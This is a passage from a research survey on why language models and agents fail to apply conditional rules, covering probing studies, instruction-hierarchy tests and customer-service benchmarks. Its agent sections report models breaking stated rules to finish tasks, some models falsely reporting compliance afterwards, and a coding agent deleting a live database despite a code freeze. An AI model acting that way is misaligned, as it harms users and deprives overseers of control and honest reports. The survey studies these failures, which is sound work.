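They then used patching to test whether this information could change the decision. They copied the model's state from a prompt that stated the constraint outright and inserted it at the layer where the probe had worked best. The table shows the average preference for the correct answer over the other one, in nats.

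| Model | Version | Before the patch | After the patch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Constraint applies | +1.40 | +7.78 | +6.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | No constraint | +1.66 | +0.82 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Constraint applies | +0.49 | +0.42 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No constraint | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.03 |

Nats measure odds on a natural logarithmic scale. Zero means the two answers are equally likely, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. When the constraint applied, the patch raised Qwen3-14B's odds of choosing the correct answer from about 4:1 to about 2,400:1. GPT-OSS-20B's odds barely changed, from 1.6:1 to 1.5:1.

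The researchers interpret this to mean that the constraint can control the decision in Qwen3-14B but normally has too little influence, while in GPT-OSS-20B the constraint is present in the hidden state but the decision doesn't depend on it.

Other studies have found information inside models that the models seem not to use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one set of cases where the model had answered incorrectly, a probe found the correct answer 74% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compares the direction representing whether a question requires a tool with the direction representing whether the model will call one. The two are nearly perpendicular in the last layers, where the model settles on its next token.

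However, perpendicular directions don't prove that the decision ignores the information. A model can represent a fact and an action in different ways and still work out the action from the fact. The models in *Test, then Route* did this when they turned a truth value into an answer word.

### Was the probe reading the constraint or the wording?

A probe can succeed by picking up any consistent difference between two sets of prompts. If the prompts with a constraint tend to describe big jobs and those without one tend to describe small errands, a probe could separate them without detecting any constraint.

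The prompts in this study probably did differ in such ways. The researchers call their scenarios "CORE100", but they drew them from the older HOB benchmark. Their data date from May 2026, and the human-validated CORE-100 wasn't ready until July. When Li and colleagues checked 100 of the older pairs for *The Model Says Walk*, only four met the standard they later used for a minimal change, so the probe was often comparing two quite different errands.

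The probe's accuracy in early layers also suggests that it detects wording. In GPT-OSS-20B it reached 82% by layer 2, only six points below its best score, and it seems unlikely that the model had worked out by then that a car must be at the car wash. The results for Qwen3-14B give more support to the researchers' view. The probe's accuracy rose from 80% at layer 3 to 94.5% at layer 27, so the later layers added useful information.

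Running the same probe on an untrained network helps show whether the probe is detecting something the model learned. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) did this in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, using probes to classify geometric drawings as having too few constraints, too many or the right number. On a scale from 0 to 1, where chance is 0.33, the probes scored 0.72–0.74 on eight trained models. They scored 0.68–0.69 on versions of the same models with random weights, which can't have learned anything about geometry, so most of the information was already available in the text of the drawing.

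Li, Krishnan and Padman report no such control. Another useful comparison would be to train the probe on a simple count of the words in each prompt. If that probe also reached about 88%, the result for GPT-OSS-20B would be almost no evidence that the model had inferred the constraint.

### What the patches can and can't show

Even if the probe did detect the constraint, the failed patch in GPT-OSS-20B is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Stating the constraint in the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 76.5% to 94.1%, while adding a neutral sentence of similar length lowered it to 69.4%. The stated constraint must have affected the decision, so the patch probably missed the path through which it did.

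That would be easy to do, because the researchers copied one token's state in one layer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested single patches by copying states from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model answered immediately. On average, only 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B produced the right answer.

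A decision may also change only when two parts of the model both receive new information, in which case patching either one alone will do nothing. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examined 185 runs in which one part of a model feeds another. In 171 of them, changing both parts at once made a predicted interaction at least ten times more visible than changing one at a time. Single patches aren't always misleading, though. In a well-studied pair of components in GPT-2, changing one altered the other's effect by only about 2.6%.

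The measurement may also have come too early. GPT-OSS-20B normally reasons in writing before it answers, but the researchers measured its preference at the end of the prompt, before this reasoning began. Its average preference was close to even in both versions, so it may not have started choosing between the answers.

The large effect in Qwen3-14B is better evidence, because it shows the copied state can change the decision. But Qwen3-14B already favored the correct answer on average before the patch, so the average doesn't show how many wrong answers the patch corrected.

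It is also unclear what the copied state carried. The researchers count the small effect on prompts without a constraint as a success because the patch rarely made the model over-apply the constraint. In *Test, then Route*, a large effect was the sign of success, and copying "false" into a prompt where the condition was true changed the answer almost every time. A state that carried only "the constraint applies" should have pushed Qwen3-14B towards driving in both versions. The later layers may have also drawn on the rest of the prompt, or the state may have carried something more specific to the original errand. Copying states from unrelated scenarios would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers mention a control of this kind but give no figures for it.

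The researchers' other evidence for a routing problem is that the strength of the probe's signal was only weakly related to the model's preference for the correct answer, with rank correlations of 0.125 in Qwen3-14B and 0.224 in GPT-OSS-20B. But if they combined the two versions of the question, the correlation could be near zero even for a model that used the constraint perfectly. The correct answer is to drive in one version and to walk in the other, so such a model would prefer the correct answer in both, while the probe's signal would be high in one and low in the other.

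### Results that changed with the later test

The study also sorts 14 models by whether they tend to over-apply constraints or miss them, using the language model Qwen3-32B as the grader. The probes and patches didn't use the grader, so its errors can't have affected them, but those errors could have affected the description of the behavior that the probes and patches are meant to explain.

Some of those results changed on the human-validated CORE-100, where a program scored the answers. In the earlier study, GPT-OSS-120B missed constraints 31% of the time and over-applied them 13% of the time. On CORE-100 it missed 13% and over-applied 24%, so over-applying became its more common error. GPT-OSS-20B, the model in the patching experiment, was in the same "under-activation" group in the earlier study, but nobody has tested it on CORE-100.

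The effect of asking models to think step by step differed even more between the two studies, which both tested it on GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1. In the earlier study, the request lowered these models' accuracy on questions without a constraint by 40–64 percentage points. On CORE-100, no model's accuracy on such questions changed by more than 1.3 points.

A grader that wrongly applies the constraint to every question, as GPT-5.4 did in the later grader test, could produce a collapse like the one in the earlier study. The scenarios and answer format changed too, so the grader may not be the only reason. The earlier study lists one accuracy of −2%, which is impossible, so at least one of its figures for models that reason before answering is wrong.

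The obvious next step is to repeat the probes and patches on CORE-100's pairs, as Li and colleagues suggest in *The Model Says Walk*. The versions in each pair differ by only a few words, so a probe would have much less unrelated wording to rely on.

### Sorting failures by the model's written reasoning

Probes and patches require access to a model's hidden states, which companies rarely give for their best models. Written reasoning is sometimes easier to obtain. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, June 2026) uses it to sort the failures of three models. In its tests, a user's message conflicts with an application's standing instructions, which take priority. This priority is in effect a conditional rule: do what the user asks unless the standing instructions forbid it.

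A program first checks whether the answer obeys the standing instructions. If it doesn't, a language model reads the reasoning and identifies the earliest stage that went wrong. The table shows how this would work if the shop's instructions limited refund approvals to 50 words and a customer asked for a long letter.

| Type of failure | What the assistant's reasoning shows |
|---|---|
| It missed an instruction | It never mentions the 50-word limit |
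| It resolved the conflict wrongly | It mentions the limit but decides that the customer's request matters more |
| It didn't carry out the right conclusion | It decides to stay under 50 words, but the email has 80 |

The researchers also varied the distance between the conflicting instructions by inserting zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges. The conflict stayed the same, so any change in performance must come from the added conversation. Failures generally became more common as the conversation grew.

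The type of failure also changed with the distance between the instructions. On 541 conflicts about features such as word counts and capital letters, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly resolved the conflict wrongly when the instructions were close together. With more conversation between them, it increasingly missed the standing instruction. Gemma-4-31B shifted in the same direction but failed much less often.

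The pattern was different on 1,860 safety conflicts, such as attempts to extract a secret code. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly resolved the conflict wrongly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reached the right conclusion and then failed to carry it out. In one case, a user asked for the standing instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning included the requirement that the answer not contain the secret code, but the pseudocode it then wrote contained it.

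Failures like this show more clearly than a probe can that a model knew a condition but didn't follow it, because the model has written down the correct decision. The most common failure depended on the model, the task and the length of the conversation, which suggests that a single explanation such as "routing, not knowledge" won't cover every model.

Written reasoning can still mislead. Kariyappa and Suh treat it as evidence, not as a complete record of how the model decided. A model may take account of an instruction without mentioning it, or write down a conclusion that has no effect on its answer. Editing the reasoning would help to test this. If the reasoning leaves out the 50-word limit, a researcher could add a sentence about it and let the model continue. An email within the limit would suggest that the omission caused the failure, while another 80-word email would suggest that the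 model had trouble with the limit itself.

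## Agents working under written company policies

In most of the tests described so far, the model reads its instructions and the facts together and answers once. A customer-service agent instead follows a policy that may run to several pages. Whether a condition holds often depends on a fact that the agent has to look up in a database or ask the customer for. The agent may also have to apply a rule 20 messages after reading it, with other requests in between. It can therefore break a rule even when the rule is in its instructions, because it never got the deciding fact or acted too early.

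### One disputed fee

Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues, in *TOD-ProcBench*, a 2025 test built from customer-service conversations, include a rule for customers who find an unexplained fee on an order. Slightly shortened, it tells the agent to:

1. Get the customer's name, account ID and order ID.
2. Check the system for the reason for the fee.
3. If the company made an error, ask for the customer's membership level. Remove the fee for Gold and Silver members, but not for Bronze and Guest members.
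4. If the company made no error, explain the fee, and remove it only as a courtesy to Gold or Silver members.

In the example conversation, a customer called Albert Sanders asks about such a fee. The agent asks for his name and pulls up the account, asks for the two IDs and verifies them, and then queries the system for the reason. It asks for his membership level last. Sanders has a guest membership, so the agent has to refuse, but it learns this only after three look-ups and three questions.

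A guest has to pay the fee whether or not the company made an error, so an agent that never checked for an error would still reach the right decision. A test that looked only at that decision would miss the skipped check. The final reply can also be hard to grade. An older automatic scoring method gave the correct refusal a compliance score of 0.85, lower than the 0.86 and 0.88 it gave to two replies that wrongly promised to remove the fee.

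### Finding the rule, checking a reply and writing one

TOD-ProcBench has 55 instruction documents like this one, with up to four levels of nested conditions. A language model wrote the documents from real dialogues between people, and human annotators checked them. The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, the model reads part of a conversation, finds the relevant instruction and predicts the agent's next action from a list of 30. In the second, it judges whether a reply follows the instruction. In the third, it writes the next reply. The table shows the English results for five of the six models.

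| Model | Right instruction | Right instruction and next action | Correct judgements of replies | Own replies judged compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.7% | 39.5% | 76.1% | 95.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 73.1% | 33.1% | 72.2% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.9% | 31.2% | 70.5% | 22.7% |
| Gemma3-27B | 61.4% | 22.2% | 69.7% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.0% | 14.5% | 72.8% | 14.4% |

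Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually found the right instruction, but even then it predicted the correct next action less than half the time. This result probably overstates the problem, because an action counted as correct only if the human agent took it next in the original conversation. Many of the 30 actions have overlapping triggers, so another choice could be just as sensible.

In the second task, half the replies came from the original human agents and the other half broke the instruction, often in a small way, so guessing would score 50%. For example, a reply might tell the customer to wait 11 days when the instruction says orders take up to 7 days to arrive.

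The scores for the third task are less reliable, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was both the judge and one of the models tested. If it accepted every compliant reply in the second task, its score of 76% there means it missed almost half of the violations. If it was equally lenient in the third task, a reported 95% would mean a true rate of about 91%. The lowest scores have another cause. Ghazarian and colleagues note that some smaller models didn't answer in the required format. Gemma3-27B scored 90% in English but 30–33% in each of six other languages, which looks more like a formatting problem than an inability to follow procedures.

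### The τ-bench family

Models in TOD-ProcBench only write text, but in *τ-bench* (2024) they can also change records in a database. The model being tested plays a service agent for an online shop or an airline, with a written policy and tools for reading and changing the records. A language model also plays the customer. *CAST* (2026), which uses τ-bench to evaluate a training method, counts 15 tools for the shop, seven of which can change data, and 13 for the airline, six of which can change data.

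The tools enforce some of the rules. If the agent enters a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules have no such check, so the agent has to apply them correctly itself. For example, the airline's free baggage allowance varies with membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

A program scores each run by comparing the agent's changes to the database with the expected ones. An agent fails if it grants a forbidden refund or refuses a permitted one, so the score catches both kinds of error that paired tests measure. But it doesn't identify the cause of a failure, which could be a misread rule, a missing look-up or a misunderstanding with the customer.

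The designers also wanted to measure reliability, because a company needs its agent to follow a rule every time. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, its score for k trials is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k trials that can be chosen from n, so pass^k is the share of those groups in which every trial succeeded. An agent that succeeds in three of four trials has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 50% and a pass^4 of 0%.

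The original test has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the designers wrote each task to have a single correct outcome under the policy. A successor, τ²-bench, added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, for example to change a phone's settings. In September 2026, Cao analysed a set of τ²-bench airline runs for *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*. GPT-5 had completed 60.0% of its trials, Kimi-K2-Thinking 47.5% and Mistral-Large-3 40.0%. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

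*SOPBench* (2025) focuses on whether agents follow the required procedure, such as verifying a customer's identity first. The paper argues that most agent tests measure only whether the agent completed the task. An early version had 663 tasks in five domains.

### Facts the agent has to find

A score on a whole task doesn't show whether the agent lacked a fact or misapplied a rule, so several studies vary one of these at a time. GroundAct, the simulated-environment test described earlier, concerns facts that the agent must discover. Its headline success rates were 85–96% with fully specified instructions and 29–53% without, but Wang and colleagues' results for each type of task show a smaller gap.

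| Type of task | Example | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Put a cup on a table | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Finding a tool | Clean a table, which requires a cloth | 89.9% | 80.0% | 85.8% |
| Noticing the need for help | Move a table too heavy for one agent | 91.0% | 77.5% | 84.5% |
| Comparing properties | Move the heaviest cup | 55.7% | 77.8% | 41.9% |
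| Several of these, with a partner | Repair a television together | 53.0% | 32.0% | 48.5% |

The 29–53% range matches only the last row, where the agent has to find a tool, work out what each partner can do, and coordinate with them. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only about five points when it had to notice that it needed a cloth or a partner, so missing information alone explains much less of the drop than the headline figures suggest.

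Wang and colleagues also tried giving agents a complete map of the environment so they didn't have to explore. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate at finding tools rose from 56% to 84%, but its success rate at noticing when it needed help fell from 65% to 43%. The researchers think the map helped agents search but made the relevant weight harder to pick out among irrelevant facts. If the same is true of customer service, pasting a customer's whole record into the prompt could prevent some errors but cause others.

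### Facts the agent can't see

Sometimes the material an agent is given doesn't show that an action would break company policy. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an office assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a colleague, David Liu. One of the three files, called "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR and managers may see, but nothing in the folder reveals this.

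The test has 60 risky cases like this one and 60 safe ones. Wu and Gong ran five models on them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and reviewed all 600 runs by hand. The models broke the hidden policy in 90–98% of the risky cases. This is weak evidence of how well models follow conditions, because the models had neither the rule nor the fact that triggered it, and their prompt told them not to "ask unnecessary questions".

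In a second, more informative version of the test, Wu and Gong put the general rules in the prompt but still hid the facts about each file and person. The violation rate in the risky cases fell from 95.3% to 40.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 54 violations to 15, while the smaller GPT-5.4 nano went only from 59 to 51.

The models still couldn't see which files were restricted, so the improvement must have come from clues in the request or from greater caution. In the safe cases, Wu and Gong counted only violations, so those cases can't show which explanation is right. A model that refused to share anything would have had a perfect score on both halves. Counting how often the models refused permitted requests would show whether the rules had made them more accurate or only more likely to refuse.

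### Earlier decisions as precedents

An agent can also break a rule when it has the fact that decides the case. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small open models a queue of ten items to process, such as old files to delete. The seventh file was under an active legal hold, so the agent should have kept it. The queue had two versions that differed only in the third file. It was an ordinary file in one version, while in the other the legal department had lifted a legal hold on it, so deleting it was correct.

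The table shows how often five of the 13 models wrongly acted on the seventh item. It combines the file task with two similar tasks about refunds and software packages.

| Model | Third item ordinary | Third item had a lifted restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.5% | 52.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 1.1% |

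All 13 models moved in the same direction, although the effect was tiny in some. The figures come from the sampling settings that produced each model's largest effect, so they are somewhat high.

To find the cause, Tian and colleagues edited the agent's history to show that it had skipped the third file instead of deleting it. The agent then became more likely to skip the seventh file too. The edit had only about a fifth of the effect when the third file was ordinary. The agents seem to have copied their decision from a similar-looking file instead of checking the new file's status.

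Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. The researchers point out that this gives the agent the answer, so the result shows where the failure occurs but does not provide a fix. Most of the models they questioned also labeled the restricted item "ALLOWED" just before acting on it, which suggests they were misjudging the condition rather than ignoring a restriction they had identified.

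The researchers also trained a probe on the hidden states of two of the models and found that it could still distinguish the restricted item from an ordinary one. But an ordinary file has no legal-hold tag, so the probe may only have detected the tag. A better test would be whether it could tell an active hold from a lifted one, which the agents failed to do.

The prompt in the main experiment didn't state that a legal hold forbids deletion, so the agents had to infer it. Tian and colleagues therefore added an explicit rule to the telecom tasks of τ²-bench that the agent may not lift a line's suspension after the contract has ended. All four models tested broke this rule more often just after correctly lifting a similar suspension than after making an unrelated change. These models could reason before acting, so the effect isn't limited to agents that answer immediately.

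Even when the error rate is small, repeating a request raises the chance of at least one error. When Tian and colleagues sent the same request to Nemotron-3.5 in ten fresh sessions, the chance of at least one violation was 18% with an ordinary third item and 75% with a lifted restriction.

### Breaking a rule to finish the job

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office scenarios in which an agent can't complete its task without breaking a rule. The agents usually had the rule on record. In one scenario, a research payment needs two signatures but has only one. The user has gone and nobody can approve anything, so the agent should do what it can, stop and report back.

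The researchers put the rule either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task pointed to. They also ran the agent either normally or under pressure to continue, in which case they told it not to leave the task unfinished and sent up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early. The table shows the average share of runs in which 12 open models broke the rule, in November 2026.

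| Where the rule appeared | No pressure to continue | Pressure to continue |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The models behind these averages fell into two groups. When the rule was in a document and there was no pressure, six models broke it in 50–66% of runs and the other six in 0.5–6.2%. Under pressure, violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

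The agents had usually seen the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. Lee and colleagues also had a language model read a sample of runs in which an agent broke a rule only under pressure. In 89% of the document cases in that sample, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Across the whole sample, agents most often justified breaking the rule by citing the user's goal.

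In the payment scenario, for example, Gemma 4 12B found the normal route blocked and stopped. After the second reminder, it noted that an exceptional payment route was only for payments that a bank had returned, then used that route anyway. When the user had stated the two-signature rule, the same model kept to it through all six reminders.

Lee and colleagues conclude that agents give more weight to rules in the user's instruction than to rules in a document. That is plausible, but the user's version also names the items that the rule covers, while in the document version the agent has to identify them from what the tools show. Tian and colleagues found that stating each item's status removed most of the effect they measured, so having to identify the items could explain some of the gap here. A third version, with the rule in the document and the affected items in the user's message, would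 separate the two explanations.

The pressure seems to increase violations mainly through the instruction to finish. Half of the additional violations came before any reminder, and reminders that contained only a notice that they were automatic made almost no difference.

A manager also could not rely on the agents' own reports. In the sample, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance after 12 of 20 violations, while Qwen3.8-27B did so after none of 10.

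### When the policy or the test is at fault

An agent can also lose marks for reading an ambiguous policy differently from the person who wrote the answer key. Cao checked the airline and shop policies in τ²-bench clause by clause. Under one airline rule, "basic economy flights cannot be modified", but another allows passengers to change cabin on any reservation, including basic economy, "without changing the flights". The policy doesn't specify whether a passenger may upgrade to economy first and then change the flight.

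The answer key is inconsistent about whether an agent should upgrade a ticket to change the flight. In one task, a passenger wants to switch to a nonstop flight, and the agent is expected to upgrade and then make the change. In another, a passenger with a family emergency wants to move a flight, and the agent is expected to refuse. GPT-5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking each tried the upgrade in one run of the second task and failed.

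A rule about delayed flights caused a similar problem. It lets the agent offer a travel certificate to a passenger who wants to change or cancel, after "changing or cancelling the reservation". In one task, the answer key included a $150 certificate but no change to the reservation. In one run, GPT-5 read the rule as requiring a change, so it changed the flights and then issued a $150 certificate. The run failed because the flights no longer matched the answer key. None of the 12 runs of this task passed.

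Cao found that such ambiguities affected seven of the 50 airline tasks (14%) and none of the 114 shop tasks. The shop's policy also has ambiguous clauses, but its tools block the actions in question, so it makes no difference how an agent reads those clauses.

Ambiguity can explain only a minority of the failures. GPT-5 failed 80 of its 200 airline runs, and 19 of those failures were on the seven affected tasks. Some of the 19 would probably have failed under a clear policy too. Excluding the seven tasks would raise its score from 60.0% to 64.5%.

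Cao also reports that the three models succeeded in 37% of runs on the affected tasks and 51% on the others, and takes this as evidence that ambiguity lowers scores. But part of that gap arises because Cao counted a task as affected only after at least one run had failed on it, which excluded ambiguous tasks that every model passed.

The 14% also counts only ambiguity, not plain mistakes in the answer key. In March 2026, the company Sierra released τ³-bench, which revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao identified, but didn't change the policy's wording. In the two upgrade tasks, for example, one passenger now asks for the upgrade and the other refuses it. This fixes both tasks, but the clause is still ambiguous for anyone writing a new one.

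In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026), Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen had two language models rate how well the expected behavior in the revised airline tasks fitted the policy. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average rating of 5.3 and GPT-5.4 gave 3.8. These ratings don't show what share of the tasks are faulty. The researchers caution that τ³-bench usually records only the final outcome, such as whether to approve a cancellation, so a judge looking for every required step will give a lower rating.

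### A deleted database

Agents also break stated conditions outside tests. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not allowed to change anything without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

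The case shows that an agent in ordinary use can break an explicit condition and do real damage. The agent also had the access to do that damage, which is a fault in the system around the model regardless of why the model acted. But one case can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other agents obeyed a freeze that week, and deleted databases get far more publicity than agents that stopped and asked.

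The case also doesn't show why the agent broke the freeze. It may have lost track of the freeze in a long session, judged that its command didn't count as a change, or put finishing its task first, as many agents did in *Unfinished-Bench*. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but a model can write such an explanation without access to what caused its action.

Developers with full records can learn more about why an agent broke a rule. Lee and colleagues cite OpenAI's August 2026 report on an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up and increasingly turned to forbidden methods on tasks they couldn't solve. With a saved copy of a session like Lemkin's, a developer could restart the agent many times from just before the deletion and repeat the freeze instruction next to the latest request in half of the runs. If the reminder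 prevented most of the deletions, the agent had probably lost track of the condition. If the agent deleted the database as often with the reminder as without it, forgetting would be an unlikely explanation.

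## What training and outside checks reveal about the cause

Restarting Lemkin's agent with a reminder about the freeze would help explain why it originally failed. Other fixes can also reveal causes. If a model follows a condition once it is given something it lacked, that lack was part of the problem. But a fix can also work without addressing the cause. Removing the agent's permission to delete databases would have saved the data whether the agent had forgotten the freeze or ignored it.

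### The same rules as text and as blocked actions

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared stating a rule with enforcing it. It tested agents in two text environments, ScienceWorld, a set of simple science experiments, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In some ScienceWorld tasks, the agent must "focus on" a thermometer before the object it is testing, and the wrong order can end the attempt at once. In WebShop, a typical error is reselecting a product option that has already taken effect.

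The system derived rules from records of earlier attempts. One version put the rules in the agent's prompt, and another turned them into a guard, a small program that checks each action before it happens. The main comparison used DeepSeek-V4-flash, with scores out of 100.

| How the agent received the rules | ScienceWorld attempts with a violation | Change in score | WebShop attempts with a violation | Change in score |
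|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 70% | – | 40% | – |
| As text | 70% | −0.2 | 39% | +0.1 or +3.3 |
| As a guard | 0% | +10.2 | 1% | +8.0 |

WebShop has two text results because one version kept replacing its written lessons and the other kept them fixed. Neither gain was statistically significant.

The guard limits the agent to these actions:

allowed actions = {a in A(h) : G(h, a) = 1}

Here h is the history so far, A(h) is the set of actions the environment offers, and G(h, a) is 1 if the guard permits action a. G does the same job as f in the formula for feasible actions. The agent may still prefer to focus on the object first, but the guard blocks that action. This makes violations impossible, so the 0% doesn't show that the model became better at following rules.

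The 0% is also partly circular, because Zhao and colleagues used the guard itself to count violations. They also counted only violations of the rules about what to focus on. Compared with hand-written guards for ScienceWorld, the learned guards blocked no actions wrongly but missed 19% of the actions that the hand-written guards blocked.

Putting the rule in the prompt as text left violations almost unchanged, which the researchers describe as a gap between knowing and doing. However, the ScienceWorld rates appear to come from only 20 attempts per version, so the test may have missed a modest effect. Besides enforcing the rule, the guard works out whether each action would break it, which the text version leaves to the model. The agents may have known the rule without recognizing when it applied.

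When a guard rejected an action, the agent saw the exact rule on its next turn and had two more tries. It found a permitted action in 88% of cases in WebShop but only 35% in ScienceWorld. A timely reminder was usually enough in WebShop, which suggests that the agent had overlooked the rule or not seen that it applied. Forgetting can't explain most of the ScienceWorld failures, because the agent had just seen the rule. It may not have known which permitted action to take instead.

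The written rules lowered the scores of two other models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-8B, while guards raised them. All three models are small or inexpensive, so a stronger model might follow the written rules much more often.

### Training small models to act on their own estimates

Unlike a guard, training changes the model, so it can test whether the model can learn the missing step. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

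In one case, a student has passed none of their courses, and the model has to decide whether to offer support. Unnecessary support costs 100, while failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. If p is the probability of dropping out, support has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 100 and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × 1,000. These are equal at:

p* = 100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 9.1%

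The costs therefore imply a branching rule, which is to offer support if the probability is at least 9.1% and otherwise do nothing. The prompt doesn't include this threshold, so the model has to infer it.

The researchers built 200 such cases in 20 domains, including loans, hospital readmissions and machine failures. They combined each case with five pairs of costs and eight wordings, such as an insurance premium or a bet. They first asked the model for a probability five times without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. Then, in a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence and the costs, and asked for a probability and a choice. This separates the error of changing the estimate because of the stakes from the error of making a choice that contradicts the estimate.

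Before training, when the models answered without showing their reasoning, between a quarter and half of their choices contradicted their own estimates. Random choices would contradict them half the time. The training examples paired each model's original estimate with the choice that follows from it. This trained the models to act consistently with their estimates but not to make the estimates more accurate, so a model that badly underestimated the risk of dropping out could still get a perfect score.

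Yamin and colleagues left five domains out of training, and each training run also left out a different pair of wordings. Choices improved almost as much in new domains as in familiar ones, with error rates within three percentage points for five of the six models. New wordings were harder. When training had left out a whole class of wording, such as all bets and trades, 16–43% of choices still contradicted the estimate, though this was fewer than before training. Unlike the choices, the estimates stayed about as stable with new wordings, but they shifted two to three times as much in new domains.

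The calculation is the same however a prompt describes the costs, so if the models had only needed to learn it, the improvement should have carried over to new wordings. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be working out from the text which cost belongs to which outcome.

Some models could do the calculation without training when they wrote it out. When the researchers asked Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen models to reason step by step, only 5–8% of their choices contradicted their estimates. After training to write out their reasoning, the two Qwen models did worse on entirely new classes of wording than they had without training, perhaps because they had learned methods tied to the wordings in the training examples.

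A second experiment tested whether models notice missing information. In half the cases, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence, such as how long the intervention takes. The model then had to identify what was missing and decline to choose. Training raised the share of cases in which models correctly said what was missing, or that nothing was, from 11–43% to 85–99.7%. A model that always answered "nothing is missing" would score 50%, so the untrained models must also have misjudged many complete cases.

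Models trained both to check for missing costs and to choose were worse at choosing. When they answered directly, 12–27% of their choices in complete cases, where no costs were missing, contradicted their own estimates, and writing out their reasoning usually made this worse. The researchers therefore used one model to check for missing costs and passed the complete cases to a second model trained only to choose. The second model's error rate was 2–18%, and the combined system handled 88–99% of all cases correctly for five of the six models. Recognizing that a decision is possible seems to be a partly separate skill from making the decision, at least in models this small.

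### Writing out the decision first

A model may also fail because irrelevant facts influence its choice. In *DecisionFlow*, Chen and colleagues had models list the options and their attributes, weight each attribute by its relevance to the instruction, and discard those with low weights. The models then turned the remaining attributes into a utility formula and chose the option with the highest score.

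The experiment used 200 medical emergencies. In one, a volunteer can save either a trapped rescue worker or a trapped looter. The instruction gives either high or low priority to a principle, such as rewarding good conduct. The two versions of the instruction work like a paired test, so the table includes GPT-4o's selectivity between them.

| Method | Correct, high priority | Correct, low priority | Selectivity |
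|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 88% | 22% | 0.10 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 87% | 47% | 0.34 |
| DecisionFlow | 90.5% | 68% | 0.59 |
| DecisionFlow without discarding attributes | 88.5% | 30.5% | 0.19 |

When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually made the same choice under opposite instructions. Most of DecisionFlow's advantage disappeared when the model kept every attribute, which suggests that facts such as a patient's conduct had influenced decisions even when the instruction made them irrelevant.

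The gain depends heavily on the cutoff for discarding attributes, which is set on a scale from 0 to 1. Average accuracy was 79% with a cutoff of 0.3, but only about 60% with 0.1 and 62% with 0.5, compared with 67% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The main result uses 0.3, and the researchers seem to have compared cutoffs on the same cases used for that result, so it probably overstates the benefit. People who reviewed 80 of the model's answers also found that weighting and discarding attributes was the least accurate step.

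DecisionFlow also raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on farming and stock choices from about 40% to 71%, but those tasks had no conditions to follow. On stocks, accuracy with DecisionFlow rose from 63% with two options to 100% with seven, although more options should make the task harder. A method that happened to rank that month's best stock first would show such a rise.

The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, and none was a reasoning model. Newer models often set out the options without a special prompt, so they may gain much less from one. The prompting fixes tested on CORE-100 in 2026 barely changed selectivity.

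### A second model that checks each change

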